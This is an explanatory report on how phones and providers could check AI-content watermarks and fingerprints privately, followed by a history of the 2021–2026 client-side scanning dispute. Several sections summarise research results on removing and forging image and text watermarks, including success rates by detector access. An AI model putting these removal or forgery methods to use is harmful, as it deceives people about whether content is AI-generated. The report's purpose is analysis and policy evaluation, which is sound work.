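| Kulshrestha and Mayer | About 30 days of computing | Yes, with some misses |
| Nine noisy bits | A download of about 300 gigabytes | Yes |
| Buckets chosen by a 20-bit prefix | A download of about 3 megabytes | Only if the copy has the same prefix |
| PIR at YPIR's speed | About 270 seconds on one core | Only if the copy has the same code |

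If a processor core costs five cents an hour, a PIR lookup costs about 0.4 cents. Google counted a million verification requests a day in October. At that rate, the provider would need about 3,100 cores running around the clock, for $3,700 a day. A large AI company could easily afford this for pictures that people choose to check, but checking all 4.5 billion images that people send each day on encrypted services would be unaffordable, at about $17 million a day, or $6 billion a year.

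Deleting fingerprints after 30 days would cut these costs by a factor of 12. Switching to a newer protocol would save less on the server's side. YPIR already runs at up to 83% of the speed at which the machine can read its memory, so a protocol from 2025 or 2026 that reads the whole registry can't be much faster on the same hardware. Some protocols avoid reading the whole registry for each query by having the phone prepare in advance. In Piano, a protocol from 2023, the phone prepares by streaming the entire database once, which for this registry would mean downloading 3.2 terabytes.

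These estimates are also optimistic because PIR fetches an entry from a known position. A phone can work out the position from an exact code, but two PDQ codes match even if up to 31 bits differ, and the phone can't determine which bits differ. The provider could use a hash that gives edited copies identical codes, as NeuralHash is meant to do, but this would miss more copies. Or its server could compare encrypted fingerprints, as Enhanced Visual Search does with landmarks, but this takes more computation per entry. Neither method would solve the problem of false matches in such a large registry.

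If the picture still carries a watermark that identifies its entry, the phone could privately fetch the 32-byte fingerprint at the cost above and compare it with the picture. Fetching the whole C2PA manifest would be far more expensive. If a manifest takes 10 kilobytes, 100 billion of them fill a petabyte, and a single lookup would use about 23 core-hours and cost more than a dollar.

Hiding who is asking takes less computation than hiding what they ask. The phone could send an ordinary fingerprint through a relay run by another company, with an anonymous token to enforce a quota. The relay would know the phone's address but couldn't read the query, and the provider would read the query without knowing whose it was. If a factory owner went to court to find out who had checked a leaked photograph of a chemical spill, the provider could confirm only that someone had checked it. This protection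 fails if the two companies cooperate, and the provider still gets the fingerprint, which *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* regards as almost as sensitive as the picture. That may be too strict for PDQ, since its fingerprints rarely led back to the right picture in the later benchmark.

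## Watermark detectors on the device or under encryption

Private lookup works for fingerprints but not for watermarks, because a watermark detector has to process the picture itself and usually contains something the provider wants to keep secret. The provider can avoid seeing a user's picture only if it publishes the detector, runs it on encrypted data, or accepts data that reveals less than the picture.

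### How a detector decides

Google's image watermark uses two neural networks, an encoder that slightly changes a finished picture and a decoder that scores any picture for signs of the mark (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, *SynthID-Image*, 2025). Google trained the networks together and altered the marked pictures before the decoder saw them, so the encoder learned to leave a pattern that survives editing without visibly changing the picture. The version for outside partners can also hide a 136-bit message, enough to give every picture its own number.

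The provider must then choose a threshold for the score. Gowal and colleagues set it by comparing a picture's score with those of pictures known to be unmarked. If Google keeps 9,999 such pictures and four of them score at least as high as the picture of the school, the probability that an unmarked picture would score this high is about (4 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.05%. Google would then report a mark if it accepts a false positive rate of up to 0.1%.

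Text watermarks work in a similar way, but the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. In the "green list" method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key and the previous token determine which tokens count as green. The model slightly favours green tokens as it writes. The detector uses the key to count them and computes

score = (*G* − *γn*) / √(*nγ*(1 − *γ*))

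where *n* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green ones, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a person who writes 200 tokens will use about 50 green ones by chance. A text with 70 has a score of 3.3, which roughly one unmarked text in a thousand would reach. A provider that accepts that error rate sets the threshold there.

### What an attacker gains from a detector

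Someone who has the key to a green-list watermark knows which tokens are green, and can swap them to remove the mark or add more to forge it. Similarly, an attacker who has an image watermark's decoder can calculate which tiny pixel changes lower or raise the score fastest. Gowal and colleagues consider removal particularly easy when the decoder is public. They don't think perfect security is possible, and aim to make attacks too expensive at scale for people who can only submit pictures to Google's service.

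Their published results cover ordinary edits, not attacks, so they don't show how well the secrecy protects against attacks. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured this for text by testing attacks with different levels of access to the detector. The tests covered several watermarks, including one equivalent to Meta's TextSeal, and the detector's false positive rate was 0.1%.

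| What the attacker can see | Removal by rephrasing the text | Removal by changing 10% of the words | Forgery by changing 10% of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| A yes or no for the whole text | 92.9% | 8.4% | 0.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5% | 97.8% | 48.3% |

Rephrasing removed most watermarks even when the attacker had no detector, so keeping the detector secret does little to stop a student who rewords an essay. Secrecy matters much more against forgery, which almost never succeeded until the attacker could see each token's score. A website that returns only yes or no reveals little. If it also shows a confidence level, an attacker can estimate each token's score by removing the token and seeing how the confidence changes.

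Limiting a phone app to yes-or-no answers doesn't protect its detector, because anyone who extracts the key from the app gets the access described in the last row of the table. A leak would also be hard to repair, because the provider can't change the watermarks in pictures people have already shared, even if it updates the detector.

Keeping the key secret doesn't rule out forgery either. Milis and colleagues also tested attackers who learned the pattern from a large collection of marked texts, without using a detector. These attackers could forge the mark in most texts when it depended on the two preceding tokens, but in at most 3% when it depended on three.

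### Detectors that anyone can download

Meta Seal is Meta's collection of open-source watermarks for images, video, audio and text. The Decoder's *Meta releases AI video watermarking model that survives common edits* reports that the collection's Video Seal and the image watermark Watermark Anything came out under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A third party has converted Watermark Anything into a format that many apps can run, and *WAM MIT ONNX* lists the detector's size as 374 megabytes. That is large for a single feature, but it fits on a modern phone, where the neighbour could use it to check pictures offline.

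The neighbour still couldn't use it to check pictures from Meta's own generator, Muse Image. Meta told Engadget that the generator's watermark, Content Seal, is proprietary, although earlier versions of the technology were open.

The open detectors also miss more marks. Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID with seven open models on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. SynthID's partner version found 99.98% of the marks, and Watermark Anything, the best of the others, found 90.62%. When the researchers combined several edits at their most severe, SynthID found 98.06% and Watermark Anything found 55.96%. Google was testing its own product, but that alone does not explain so large a gap.

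Forgery is the bigger weakness because Meta released the program that adds the mark along with the detector. Anyone can put the mark on a real photograph of a fire, so a positive result shows only that somebody ran the program.

A provider can publish the code for a text watermark without revealing the secret, because the key is separate. TextSeal's code is public, but a company that uses it chooses its own keys. Milis and colleagues propose publishing half of the secret as well. TextSeal has two keys and picks one at random for each token, so the provider can publish one and keep the other. A phone checks the text with the public key. The provider can check it with both keys and also test for tampering, because someone who exploits the public key will change one half of the signal much more than the other.

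To test for tampering, the provider subtracts each token's private score from its public score and adds up the differences. In an untouched text, either score is equally likely to be higher, so reversing the sign of some differences at random should give a similar total. The provider does this many times and suspects tampering if the real total is unusually far from zero.

This protects the provider better than it protects the people a forgery would harm. In the strongest forgery test, the attackers had the public key, knew about the tampering test and changed 20% of the words. They fooled the public detector 99.9% of the time and got past both of the provider's private tests 44.7% of the time. Milis and colleagues describe the added risk as real but bounded. That is fair for removing the watermark, but almost nobody could forge it this way before the release of the public key. A positive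 result on a phone would be a reasonable hint, but weak evidence against a student accused of cheating.

### Watermarks that contain a signature

If a watermark contained a digital signature, as C2PA's metadata does, any phone could check it but only the provider could create it. *DHMark* (2026), which proposes a public-key watermark for text, calls this public verifiability. Watermark Anything offers only public detection, which lets anyone run the detector but does not guarantee that only the provider can create the watermark.

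*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide a signature in a model's choice of words. The model writes a passage, signs it, and encodes the signature bit by bit in the text that follows. For each bit, it drafts a few tokens and computes a public hash of them that comes out as 0 or 1, redrafting until the hash matches the bit. A phone can recompute the hashes, read off the signature and check it. The researchers prove that nobody can forge the signature without the secret key.

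A compact signature has 384 bits, so if each bit needs eight tokens, the signature alone takes 3,072 tokens, or about 2,300 English words. Few messages in the neighbours' chat would be that long. Milis and colleagues say the method is also fragile, because detection works only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the whole document came from the provider's model. *DHMark* claims only that a signature shows the presence of evidence that the provider authorised. Someone could put a marked passage inside a defamatory letter and let readers assume that AI wrote all of it.

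Pictures have more room for hidden data than text does. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, start with a simple version that writes the signature into the last bit of each colour value. This changes a brightness of 200 to 201 at most, which nobody can see, and the signature covers only the other bits, so adding it doesn't invalidate it. But compressing the picture destroys it. Their robust version works differently:

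1. The provider computes a fingerprint of the picture and signs the fingerprint.
2. It hides the fingerprint and the signature in the picture with a robust watermark.
3. The phone extracts both and checks the signature with the public key.
4. The phone computes the picture's fingerprint itself and compares it with the signed one.

The last step keeps people from copying a watermark from an AI picture onto a real photograph, as do the fingerprints that C2PA suggests storing in manifests. The phone never holds a secret.

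The watermark must hold both items, but a signature alone takes 384 to 512 bits and SynthID can hold only 136. The researchers expect capacity to grow. They also suggest that the watermark could instead hold a short reference to a database, but that would create the same privacy problem as C2PA's online lookups.

The fingerprint is the more serious problem. The researchers tested whether fingerprinting models rated an edited copy of a picture as closer to the original than an unrelated picture. The copy detector SSCD did so 98.6% of the time, but only 5.7% of the time, far worse than guessing, when an attacker changed each colour value by at most 4 of 256 levels. An attacker could therefore take the signed fingerprint from an AI picture, hide it in a real photograph, and adjust the photograph until the fingerprints match. DINOv2, also tested, resisted attacks better but not well enough.

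### Is the trade-off permanent?

At present, a provider that wants people to check watermarks on their own devices has to accept a mark that is easier to remove or forge. Fairoze and colleagues prove that a publicly detectable watermark can be unforgeable if it combines a robust watermark that has enough room, a secure signature and a fingerprint that resists forged matches. Present machine learning can't yet provide such a fingerprint. This limit may last a long time, because the researchers expect any public detector based on deep learning to face similar attacks.

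Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under assumptions they consider natural, an attacker can remove any watermark without much loss of quality. The attacker needs only a way to make small changes to the content and a way to judge whether it is still good. The proof also covers watermarks with secret detectors, so it doesn't show that local detection causes the problem. Keeping the detector secret can make removal slower and more expensive, but it can't prevent removal if the assumptions hold.

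*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) cites work by Qi Pang and colleagues that finds an inherent conflict between robustness and public detectability. The evidence comes mainly from attacks on existing text watermarks, and nobody has yet proved that the conflict holds for all possible ones.

### Checking content that the provider can't read

Encryption could avoid the trade-off by keeping the detector on the provider's server while hiding the content from the provider. Zero-knowledge proofs seem suited to this, but they have mostly been used to prove that a provider ran its detector correctly without revealing the key. In PVMark, which does this for text, the provider publishes a commitment to the key in advance, so it can't deny that its model wrote a text by testing it with the wrong key.

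On a server with a graphics card, Duan and colleagues took about 30 seconds to prepare and compute the proof for a 2,000-token text with a green-list watermark, and 175 seconds with SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark. Checking the proof took less than two seconds. A proof like this could help a student who distrusts a provider's accusation, but both the provider and the person checking the proof see the whole text. The provider would also have to change a function inside the watermark to make the proofs practical, so it couldn't prove anything about text it had marked with the old function.

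The blinding step from the toy example of private set intersection could hide the text from the provider. The phone would blind each token together with the ones before it and work out from the provider's reply whether the token was green. The provider would learn only the length of the text. A 200-token message would need 200 of these steps, which a server can do in a fraction of a second. However, the provider would have to build its watermark from the start on a function that works with blinded inputs.

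But the phone would then have the score of every token, and attackers with that access removed 97.8% of marks and forged 48.3%. The protocol has to hide the text from the provider and the scores from the phone, and reveal only the final yes-or-no result.

General methods for secure two-party computation can do this for text with a tolerable amount of data traffic. If the watermark chose its green tokens with AES, a standard cipher, each token would need about 0.2 megabytes of traffic, assuming both sides follow the protocol. A 200-token message would need about 40 megabytes, and a 2,000-token essay about 400. A teacher could wait for an essay to be checked this way, but a chat app couldn't check every message.

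Pictures are harder to check under encryption because the detector is a large neural network. In 2022, Zhicong Huang and colleagues tested Cheetah, a protocol for running a neural network on one party's data without revealing the data or the network. Running an ordinary image classifier with about 25 million parameters took up to two and a half minutes and 2.3 gigabytes of traffic. Watermark Anything's detector is probably about four times as large, judging by its file size. Newer protocols are faster, but even half a minute and a gigabyte of traffic is too much for someone checking a picture on a phone. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines to run watermark detectors on most of the content shared on the web, and doing this under encryption would take far too much computing and traffic.

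Fingerprints are easier to encrypt because they are short. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) proposes searching a provider's registry with encrypted fingerprints, in a system where several parties must cooperate to decrypt anything. The system doesn't look for watermarks, so it depends on a registry, and a large registry produces false matches.

Encryption also makes attackers harder to spot. A server's operator can notice someone submitting hundreds of slightly different versions of the same picture, but not if the pictures are encrypted, so the operator has to rely on limiting the number of queries. For text this may be enough, since a yes-or-no answer from the detector helped attackers only a little in the tests by Milis and colleagues.

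### Sending less than the picture

The EU's Code encourages providers to request a derivative of the picture instead of the picture itself. A fingerprint, the obvious candidate, can't show whether the picture carries a watermark.

A watermark detector needs a picture's fine detail, and a version that keeps this detail usually also shows what is in the picture. Shrinking the picture to 512 by 512 pixels doesn't hide a face, and subtracting a blurred copy leaves the outlines of people and buildings. The phone could run the first part of the detector's neural network and send only the resulting numbers. However, attackers can often reconstruct a recognisable picture from such numbers, and the provider would have to publish part of its detector.

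Google's defence against forgery makes this harder. Gowal and colleagues train the encoder to make each mark depend on its picture, so that a mark copied from one picture won't work on another. If the phone removed everything that revealed the picture's subject, it could also remove what the detector needs to recognise the mark. None of the watermarks described here comes with a derivative that solves this problem, so for pictures the Code's suggestion is still closer to a research goal than a product feature.

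Anyone can use a cruder method, which is to crop the picture before uploading it, as long as the detector tolerates cropping. The neighbour could upload only a piece that shows smoke and sky, which would reveal very little about the people outside the school. A positive result would still be informative, but a negative one would prove less than usual, because Meta's detector often failed on heavily cropped images in the Reuters test.

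### A public signpost and a secret watermark

In the signpost arrangement, the provider puts a robust secret watermark in each picture, along with a weak public mark, the signpost, that only identifies which provider to ask. If the neighbour's phone finds Google's signpost, for example, it offers to send the picture to Google, which checks for the secret watermark.

A signpost would need only seven bits to identify any of the Code's 103 provider signatories, since seven bits distinguish 128 companies. Watermark Anything already holds 32 bits. A designer can use the spare capacity to repeat the seven bits, which makes them more likely to survive a screenshot.

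For text, the nearest equivalent is the public half of TextSeal. An app could store one public key for each provider and test a message against all of them on the phone. To keep the overall false positive rate at about 0.1% with 103 keys, each test would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000, so the app would miss more short watermarked messages.

Attackers can remove or forge the signpost, but the consequences are limited. If someone puts Google's signpost on a real photograph, Google's secret check should find nothing, and the neighbour will have sent one company a picture unnecessarily. Forgery could still do harm if someone added a company's signpost to a leaked photograph so that journalists who check it send it to that company. The phone should therefore name the provider and ask before it uploads anything.

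If someone removes the signpost, the robust watermark may still be detectable when a neighbour uploads the picture. Milis and colleagues found that attackers who edited a text only until the public detector stopped responding usually failed to get past the provider's private test, because their edits had weakened both halves about equally. That result is for text with two marks of equal strength. Whether it also holds for pictures probably depends on how different the two marks are, since an attack that damages one may leave the other almost untouched.

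The provider also has to decide how strong to make the signpost. Both marks have to stay invisible, and Gowal and colleagues found that a watermark designer always trades robustness against picture quality and the amount of hidden data. A stronger signpost therefore leaves less room for the secret watermark, but a weaker one will disappear from more of the pictures that people crop and forward, which brings back the need to try many detectors. The stronger signpost is probably the better choice, because most people only want to know whether a picture is likely to be AI-made, and they can check that without uploading the picture if the signpost survives ordinary sharing.

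## The client-side scanning dispute, 2021 to 2026

A check on the user's phone protects privacy only as long as the software keeps the result there, and the publisher can change the software with an update. The best evidence of whether a publisher will do so is what companies, legislatures and courts have done with similar software, since cryptography can't show this. The longest record is of client-side scanning for images of child abuse, which Apple proposed in 2021 and the EU and the UK have debated since.

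### Apple's plan and its withdrawal

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check iPhone users' photographs for child abuse images. In 2020 it had sent 265 reports of suspected images to the American clearing house for such reports, while Facebook had sent more than 20 million. Most large companies found these images by scanning files on their servers. Apple's check would have run on the iPhone, and only on photographs bound for its iCloud storage service.

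Eight days later, Apple published a threat-model review, a document that sets out what an attacker or a government might try and how the design would stop it. It required that the list contain only abuse images, that every user in the world have the same list and software, and that nobody could secretly change either. Apple also promised to refuse any government request to add other pictures.

Apple argued that the check should run on the phone rather than on a server, because researchers can take apart the software on a phone but can't see what a company's servers search for. Developers soon showed that such inspection was possible when they extracted NeuralHash and exposed its false matches.

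More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop its client-side scanning plan. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The same day, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data, including photographs, which prevents Apple from scanning photographs on its servers for users who turn it on.

Apple explained the decision in August 2023, after a child-safety group called the Heat Initiative urged it to detect abuse images in iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied in a letter, published by Wired, that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new weaknesses to exploit. He also warned of a "slippery slope of unintended consequences", in which searching for one kind of content creates a desire to search for others and to search encrypted messages.

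Apple had rejected almost the same objections two years earlier. Nobody had broken its cryptographic proofs in the meantime, so the change was in Apple's view of the demands that would follow. This change is significant evidence because Apple knew the design better than anyone and had publicly defended it. But the letter also defended a decision that had spared the company a great deal of trouble. Others still want Apple to reverse that decision. In December 2024, a victim of child abuse sued Apple for abandoning the system, in a case that could cover 2,680 people.

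### The case for scanning

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson made the most careful case for scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). Both were senior technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, but presented the paper as their own views, not government policy.

Levy and Robinson think that arguing about encryption and safety in general terms is unproductive. They distinguish several kinds of harm, such as offenders exchanging known images, adults grooming children, and teenagers consensually sharing pictures of themselves, and consider what would help with each. For known images, they favour checking pictures on the phone against a list, and suggest that several child-protection groups vouch for the list so that no government can alter it alone. For grooming, they suggest that a language model on the child's phone could warn the child and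 recommend reporting the conversation. They conclude that client-side scanning could be safe in many situations but needs more work.

Ross Anderson, one of the fourteen researchers behind *Bugs in our pockets*, replied in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022) that software for spotting grooming in text is wrong too often, perhaps 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, it would flag 50,000 of every million innocent conversations it checked. Anderson thought children would gain more from better social work and local policing. His objection about errors is strongest against automatic reporting. A false warning that only the child sees does much less damage, although a child who sees many of them will probably learn to ignore them.

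Child-protection groups stress how much abuse goes undetected without scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and helps remove them, published the *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) two days before an EU legal exemption for scanning expired. The signatories called the loss of legal clarity an immediate challenge for child protection. The director of the EU police agency Europol had just warned that investigations would suffer, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*.

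*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), an overview by the anoni.net community, reports that the IWF also maintains that the technology for matching known images is effective, already in use and good for privacy. This is plausible for known images, because somebody has already looked at every picture on the list. It doesn't carry over to new images or grooming, where software has to judge the content itself. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, argues that the law should treat known-image matching and the detection of new material separately, and require a credible plan for validating the latter before anyone uses it.

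Some of the evidence for scanning concerns public content. The same overview reports that Spain's representative in the EU talks cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that civil-society groups had found on TikTok. The videos are a good reason to search TikTok, but if they were public, as most on TikTok are, they provide little evidence about private messages.

### The EU's proposal shrinks

The European Commission proposed its regulation on child sexual abuse on 11 May 2022. Under the draft, authorities could order a messaging service to search for known and new abuse images and for grooming, for up to two years at a time. The draft made no exception for encrypted services. Because these services can't search messages on their servers, an order would in practice have forced them to scan on users' phones.

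Over the next three and a half years, the proposal became much narrower. The Parliament's position of November 2023 protected encrypted messages and allowed detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time, and with a judicial authority's approval. By July 2025, the draft before the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, had dropped text and audio and covered only images and web links. Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* reports that the narrower version still drew an open letter from scientists in 34 countries.

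In November 2025 EU governments dropped compulsory detection. Denmark, which chaired the Council at the time, cited concerns about fundamental rights and cybersecurity, as well as doubts that accurate technology existed, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of EU Council gets green light*. The Council's position kept a duty for services to assess the risk of abuse (Pingen 2025, *CSAM Regulation*), and the governments wanted to make voluntary scanning permanent.

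EU rules on the confidentiality of communications generally bar messaging companies from searching messages without consent, so voluntary scanning needs a legal exemption. A temporary exemption had allowed companies to search for child abuse since August 2021. On 26 March 2026, the Parliament refused to extend it, and it expired on 3 April. The next day, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*.

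The exemption returned in July after the Council adopted a position on the proposal, which the Parliament had already rejected. The Council of the EU's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026), a note written in June, described this step as "without precedent in the present circumstances". At that stage, the Parliament can stop a law only with an absolute majority of all its members, so abstentions and absences effectively help it pass. Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* reports that the opponents fell short of that majority.

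The new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028 and is stricter than the old one. *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) doesn't apply to communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter most for client-side scanning, which examines a picture just before the phone encrypts it. The exemption also covers only the search for child abuse. A person must confirm new material or suspected grooming before the company reports it, and companies must publish their error rates and delete data within 12 months of identifying a suspected case.

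Negotiators haven't finished the permanent law, and their provisional agreement on encryption is unclear. According to the Council of the EU's June note, the law will cover encrypted communications but will not undermine encryption or oblige companies to decrypt messages or give access to them. According to another Council note, the agreed paragraph excludes encrypted content, so companies may not search it even voluntarily.

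The difference could decide whether client-side scanning is lawful. A company that voluntarily scans pictures on the phone could claim to respect the June version, because it decrypts nothing on its server and is under no duty to scan. The agreed paragraph also says the regulation must not "circumvent" encryption, which seems to rule out scanning on the phone, but a court might have to decide.

On 1 December, the French news outlet Contexte published a leaked document that put even this protection in doubt. The journalist Markus Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, the current chair of the Council, has proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer expressly protect encrypted messages. The German bar association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), a former member of the Parliament who campaigns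 against the wider plan, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter opposing it.

The governments and the Parliament also disagree about unencrypted messages. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants searches for known images only, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) quotes Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, as saying that courts would strike down any law that permitted mass surveillance. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Irish presidency hopes to conclude the talks on 8 December and that the IWF is pressing it to do so. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption stays in force.

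### The UK's power in reserve

The UK has kept the power that the EU's governments gave up. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse content, including in private messages. If no suitable technology exists, Ofcom can order the service to make its best efforts to develop some. A service that refuses can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

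The UK's Online Safety Act doesn't exempt encrypted services. Signal threatened to leave the country over it, and WhatsApp said it would not weaken its encryption. In September 2023, shortly before the Act passed, a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could order scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Opponents took this as a retreat, but the government said its position had not changed, and Parliament left the power in the Act.

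Before Ofcom can use the power, the government must approve the accuracy standards, Ofcom must accredit a tool against them, and an independent expert must report on the service concerned. Ofcom consulted on the standards from December 2024 to March 2025 and had not accredited any tool by the end of 2025. These steps might stop a poor scanner, but they test accuracy, and an accurate scanner can still search for the wrong things if somebody changes the list of material it looks for.

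The Act bars Ofcom's codes of practice, which tell services how to meet their ordinary duties, from recommending that services use automated tools to analyse private messages. Only an individual order can require that, and only for child abuse content, because the Act's power over terrorist content is limited to public posts.

### Testing the objections

Abelson and colleagues argue that a company or government can add to the list of material the scanner looks for, that users can't check what the list contains, and that offenders can evade the scanner while others turn it against innocent people. If so, only policy limits what the scanner looks for. The record since 2004 supports some of these objections better than others.

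Blocking systems have expanded beyond their original purpose. In 2004 BT, the largest British internet provider, introduced a filter called Cleanfeed to block web addresses on the Internet Watch Foundation's list of child abuse sites. In 2011 the High Court ordered BT to use the same technology to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge reasoned that BT already had the technology and that the cost would be modest. Other rights holders sought similar orders, and courts later ordered internet providers to block shops that sold counterfeit goods.

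Companies also extend such systems voluntarily. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a shared database for recognising terrorist content by its hashes, a method services already used for child abuse images. In 2021 the organisation that runs the database decided to add attackers' manifestos and links. Many people would welcome both changes, but they show how easily companies can extend a technique justified by one uniquely clear crime to material that takes much more judgement to define.

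The EU's proposal narrowed instead, losing text, audio, compulsory orders and, provisionally, encrypted messages. But it was still a plan, and nobody had built a scanner for encrypted chats that the EU would have had to dismantle. Apple's plan ended at the same stage. Cleanfeed was already running, which was why the court found it reasonable to extend it. The cases are few, and scanners whose purpose changed would attract more attention than others, but they suggest that lawmakers find it much easier to stop a scanner before anyone has built it.

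Pressure to widen the EU scheme began while it was still a proposal. Balkan Insight reported in 2023 that Europol officials had told the Commission, two months after it published the proposal, that other areas of crime would also benefit from detection. Some governments now want the option of restoring later what they may have to drop from the scheme. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Croatia said it would accept leaving out grooming only as a last resort, and asked for a later review to consider including it.

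For auditing, the EU has tried to rely on published reports instead of inspection by users. Companies that used the first exemption had to report how much data they processed and how often they were wrong. Yet a representative of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft, quoted in the anoni.net overview, points out that the Commission's own assessment leaves unclear whether mass scanning is proportionate. The new exemption prescribes a standard form for the reports, which should make the figures comparable, but the reports still won't reveal what is on the list.

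The claim that scanners can be turned against people rests mainly on experiments, such as the models with hidden face recognition and the tampered lists that flag photographs of one room. There is better evidence of harm from accidental errors. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the picture as abuse. Google closed the man's account, and the police investigated and cleared him. Google still refused to restore the account, The New York Times reported in 2022. The scan ran on Google's server and used a classifier. The case is evidence against assuming that human review will correct a classifier's mistakes, but not against matching known images.

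The last objection, that only policy limits a scanner, has held up best. Policy has kept compulsory client-side scanning out of EU law since 2022, but it has needed defending at every stage. The Parliament's refusal in March 2026 lasted less than four months. When the legal basis for scanning expired, companies announced that they would keep scanning without it.

Apple's promise to refuse government demands was tested in a related case in the UK. The Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its optional iCloud encryption from new UK users instead of building that access. Apple kept its promise, but British users were left with less protection than they would otherwise have had.

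### How far this carries over to AI labels

Suppose the neighbours' messaging app reads the Content Credentials of the picture of the burning school and shows a label beside it. Much of the argument against Apple's plan doesn't apply to this check, and some of it applies only as long as the check doesn't change.

Apple had to keep its list secret, because publishing it would have helped offenders test which pictures were on it. Users therefore had to trust the organisations that supplied the images. The C2PA standard is public, so outsiders can check what C2PA software looks for. A secret watermark key or a registry of fingerprints would again leave users unable to tell what counted as a match.

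A public mark can also identify the signer, so an app could easily pick out every picture signed by a particular newspaper. Someone must maintain the list of trusted signers, and a government that disliked the newspaper could press for its removal. If that happened, the newspaper's genuine photographs would reach readers without a trusted record. Removing a signer is the reverse of adding a picture to Apple's list, and it would be more visible, because the newspaper could check the published list of signers.

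Who receives the result matters most. Apple's plan would have reported users to the company, which could have passed them on to the authorities, whereas a label informs the person looking at the picture. Since 2021, Apple has extended Communication Safety, which warns children about nude pictures, from Messages to other apps and from photos to videos. It has also turned the feature on by default for children under 13 and added gore and violence. The feature still reports nothing to Apple. An on-device check can therefore cover more kinds of content without starting to report people, at least when the company doesn't want the reports.

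Governments may want phones to do more than warn children about nude images. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that British ministers wanted Apple and Google to build blocking of nude images into their phones, with adults proving their age to switch it off. Pictures would still stay on the phone, but the block would replace a warning that a child could dismiss, and even adults would need permission to remove it.

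The third difference is whether software checks every picture or only those the user asks it to check. The difference is small for now, because a local check discloses nothing, but it would become large if an update started to send out results. People used Google's tools a million times a day in October. If they checked pictures in chats about that often, they would check one in 4,500 of the 4.5 billion images sent each day. An update that reported results would expose only those pictures if checks ran on request, but every picture if checks ran automatically.

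The penalties also differ, since a match with Apple's list could have led to a criminal investigation, while a wrong AI label usually leads to embarrassment or disbelief. Legislators can cite the rape of children as a reason to search everyone's messages, but nobody can make a comparable case for finding AI-generated cartoons, so the political pressure to scan chats for AI marks should be weaker.

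A check that seems harmless can also become law with fewer safeguards than one that is widely feared. After years of argument, the EU's exemption for child abuse scanning now limits the purpose of the scanning, the storage period and the reports to the police. California's legislators set no comparable limits on what platforms may do with the provenance data they detect.

AI marks will not always be used only for labelling. AI-generated child abuse images are illegal in many countries, and some countries also punish sexual or electoral deepfakes. Police investigating such an image would want to know who received it, and an obvious step would be to ask the operator of an app that already recognised its mark. Most marked images would be lawful, so the app would have to combine the mark with a classifier or a list of known images to find the illegal ones. That would be similar to the scanning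 Apple proposed.

EU law already restricts server-side searches of unencrypted private messages for AI marks. The exemption of July 2026 covers only child abuse, and the regulation states that the ordinary confidentiality rules govern everything else. A company that ran such a search couldn't rely on the exemption and would probably need its users' consent.

### What would turn a label reader into a scanner

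Four changes would move an app from informing its users towards inspecting them.

| Change | Effect in the neighbours' chat | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory operation | The app checks every picture, and the neighbours can't turn the check off | California's duty on large platforms from January 2027 |
| Reporting | The company or the police learn who sent or received a marked picture | Apple's plan of 2021 |
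| Blocking unlabelled files | A neighbour can't send a photograph that has lost its record | India's rule that no synthetic content may appear without a declaration or label |
| A remotely updated list | The app starts looking for something else without the neighbours noticing | The encrypted list in Apple's software updates |

Reporting alone makes the app a scanner in Abelson and colleagues' sense, even if users chose to install it. The other three changes make reporting more harmful or easier to introduce. A mandatory check produces a result for every picture, so a government that later wanted reports would need only a small amendment. The court that extended Cleanfeed reasoned the same way.

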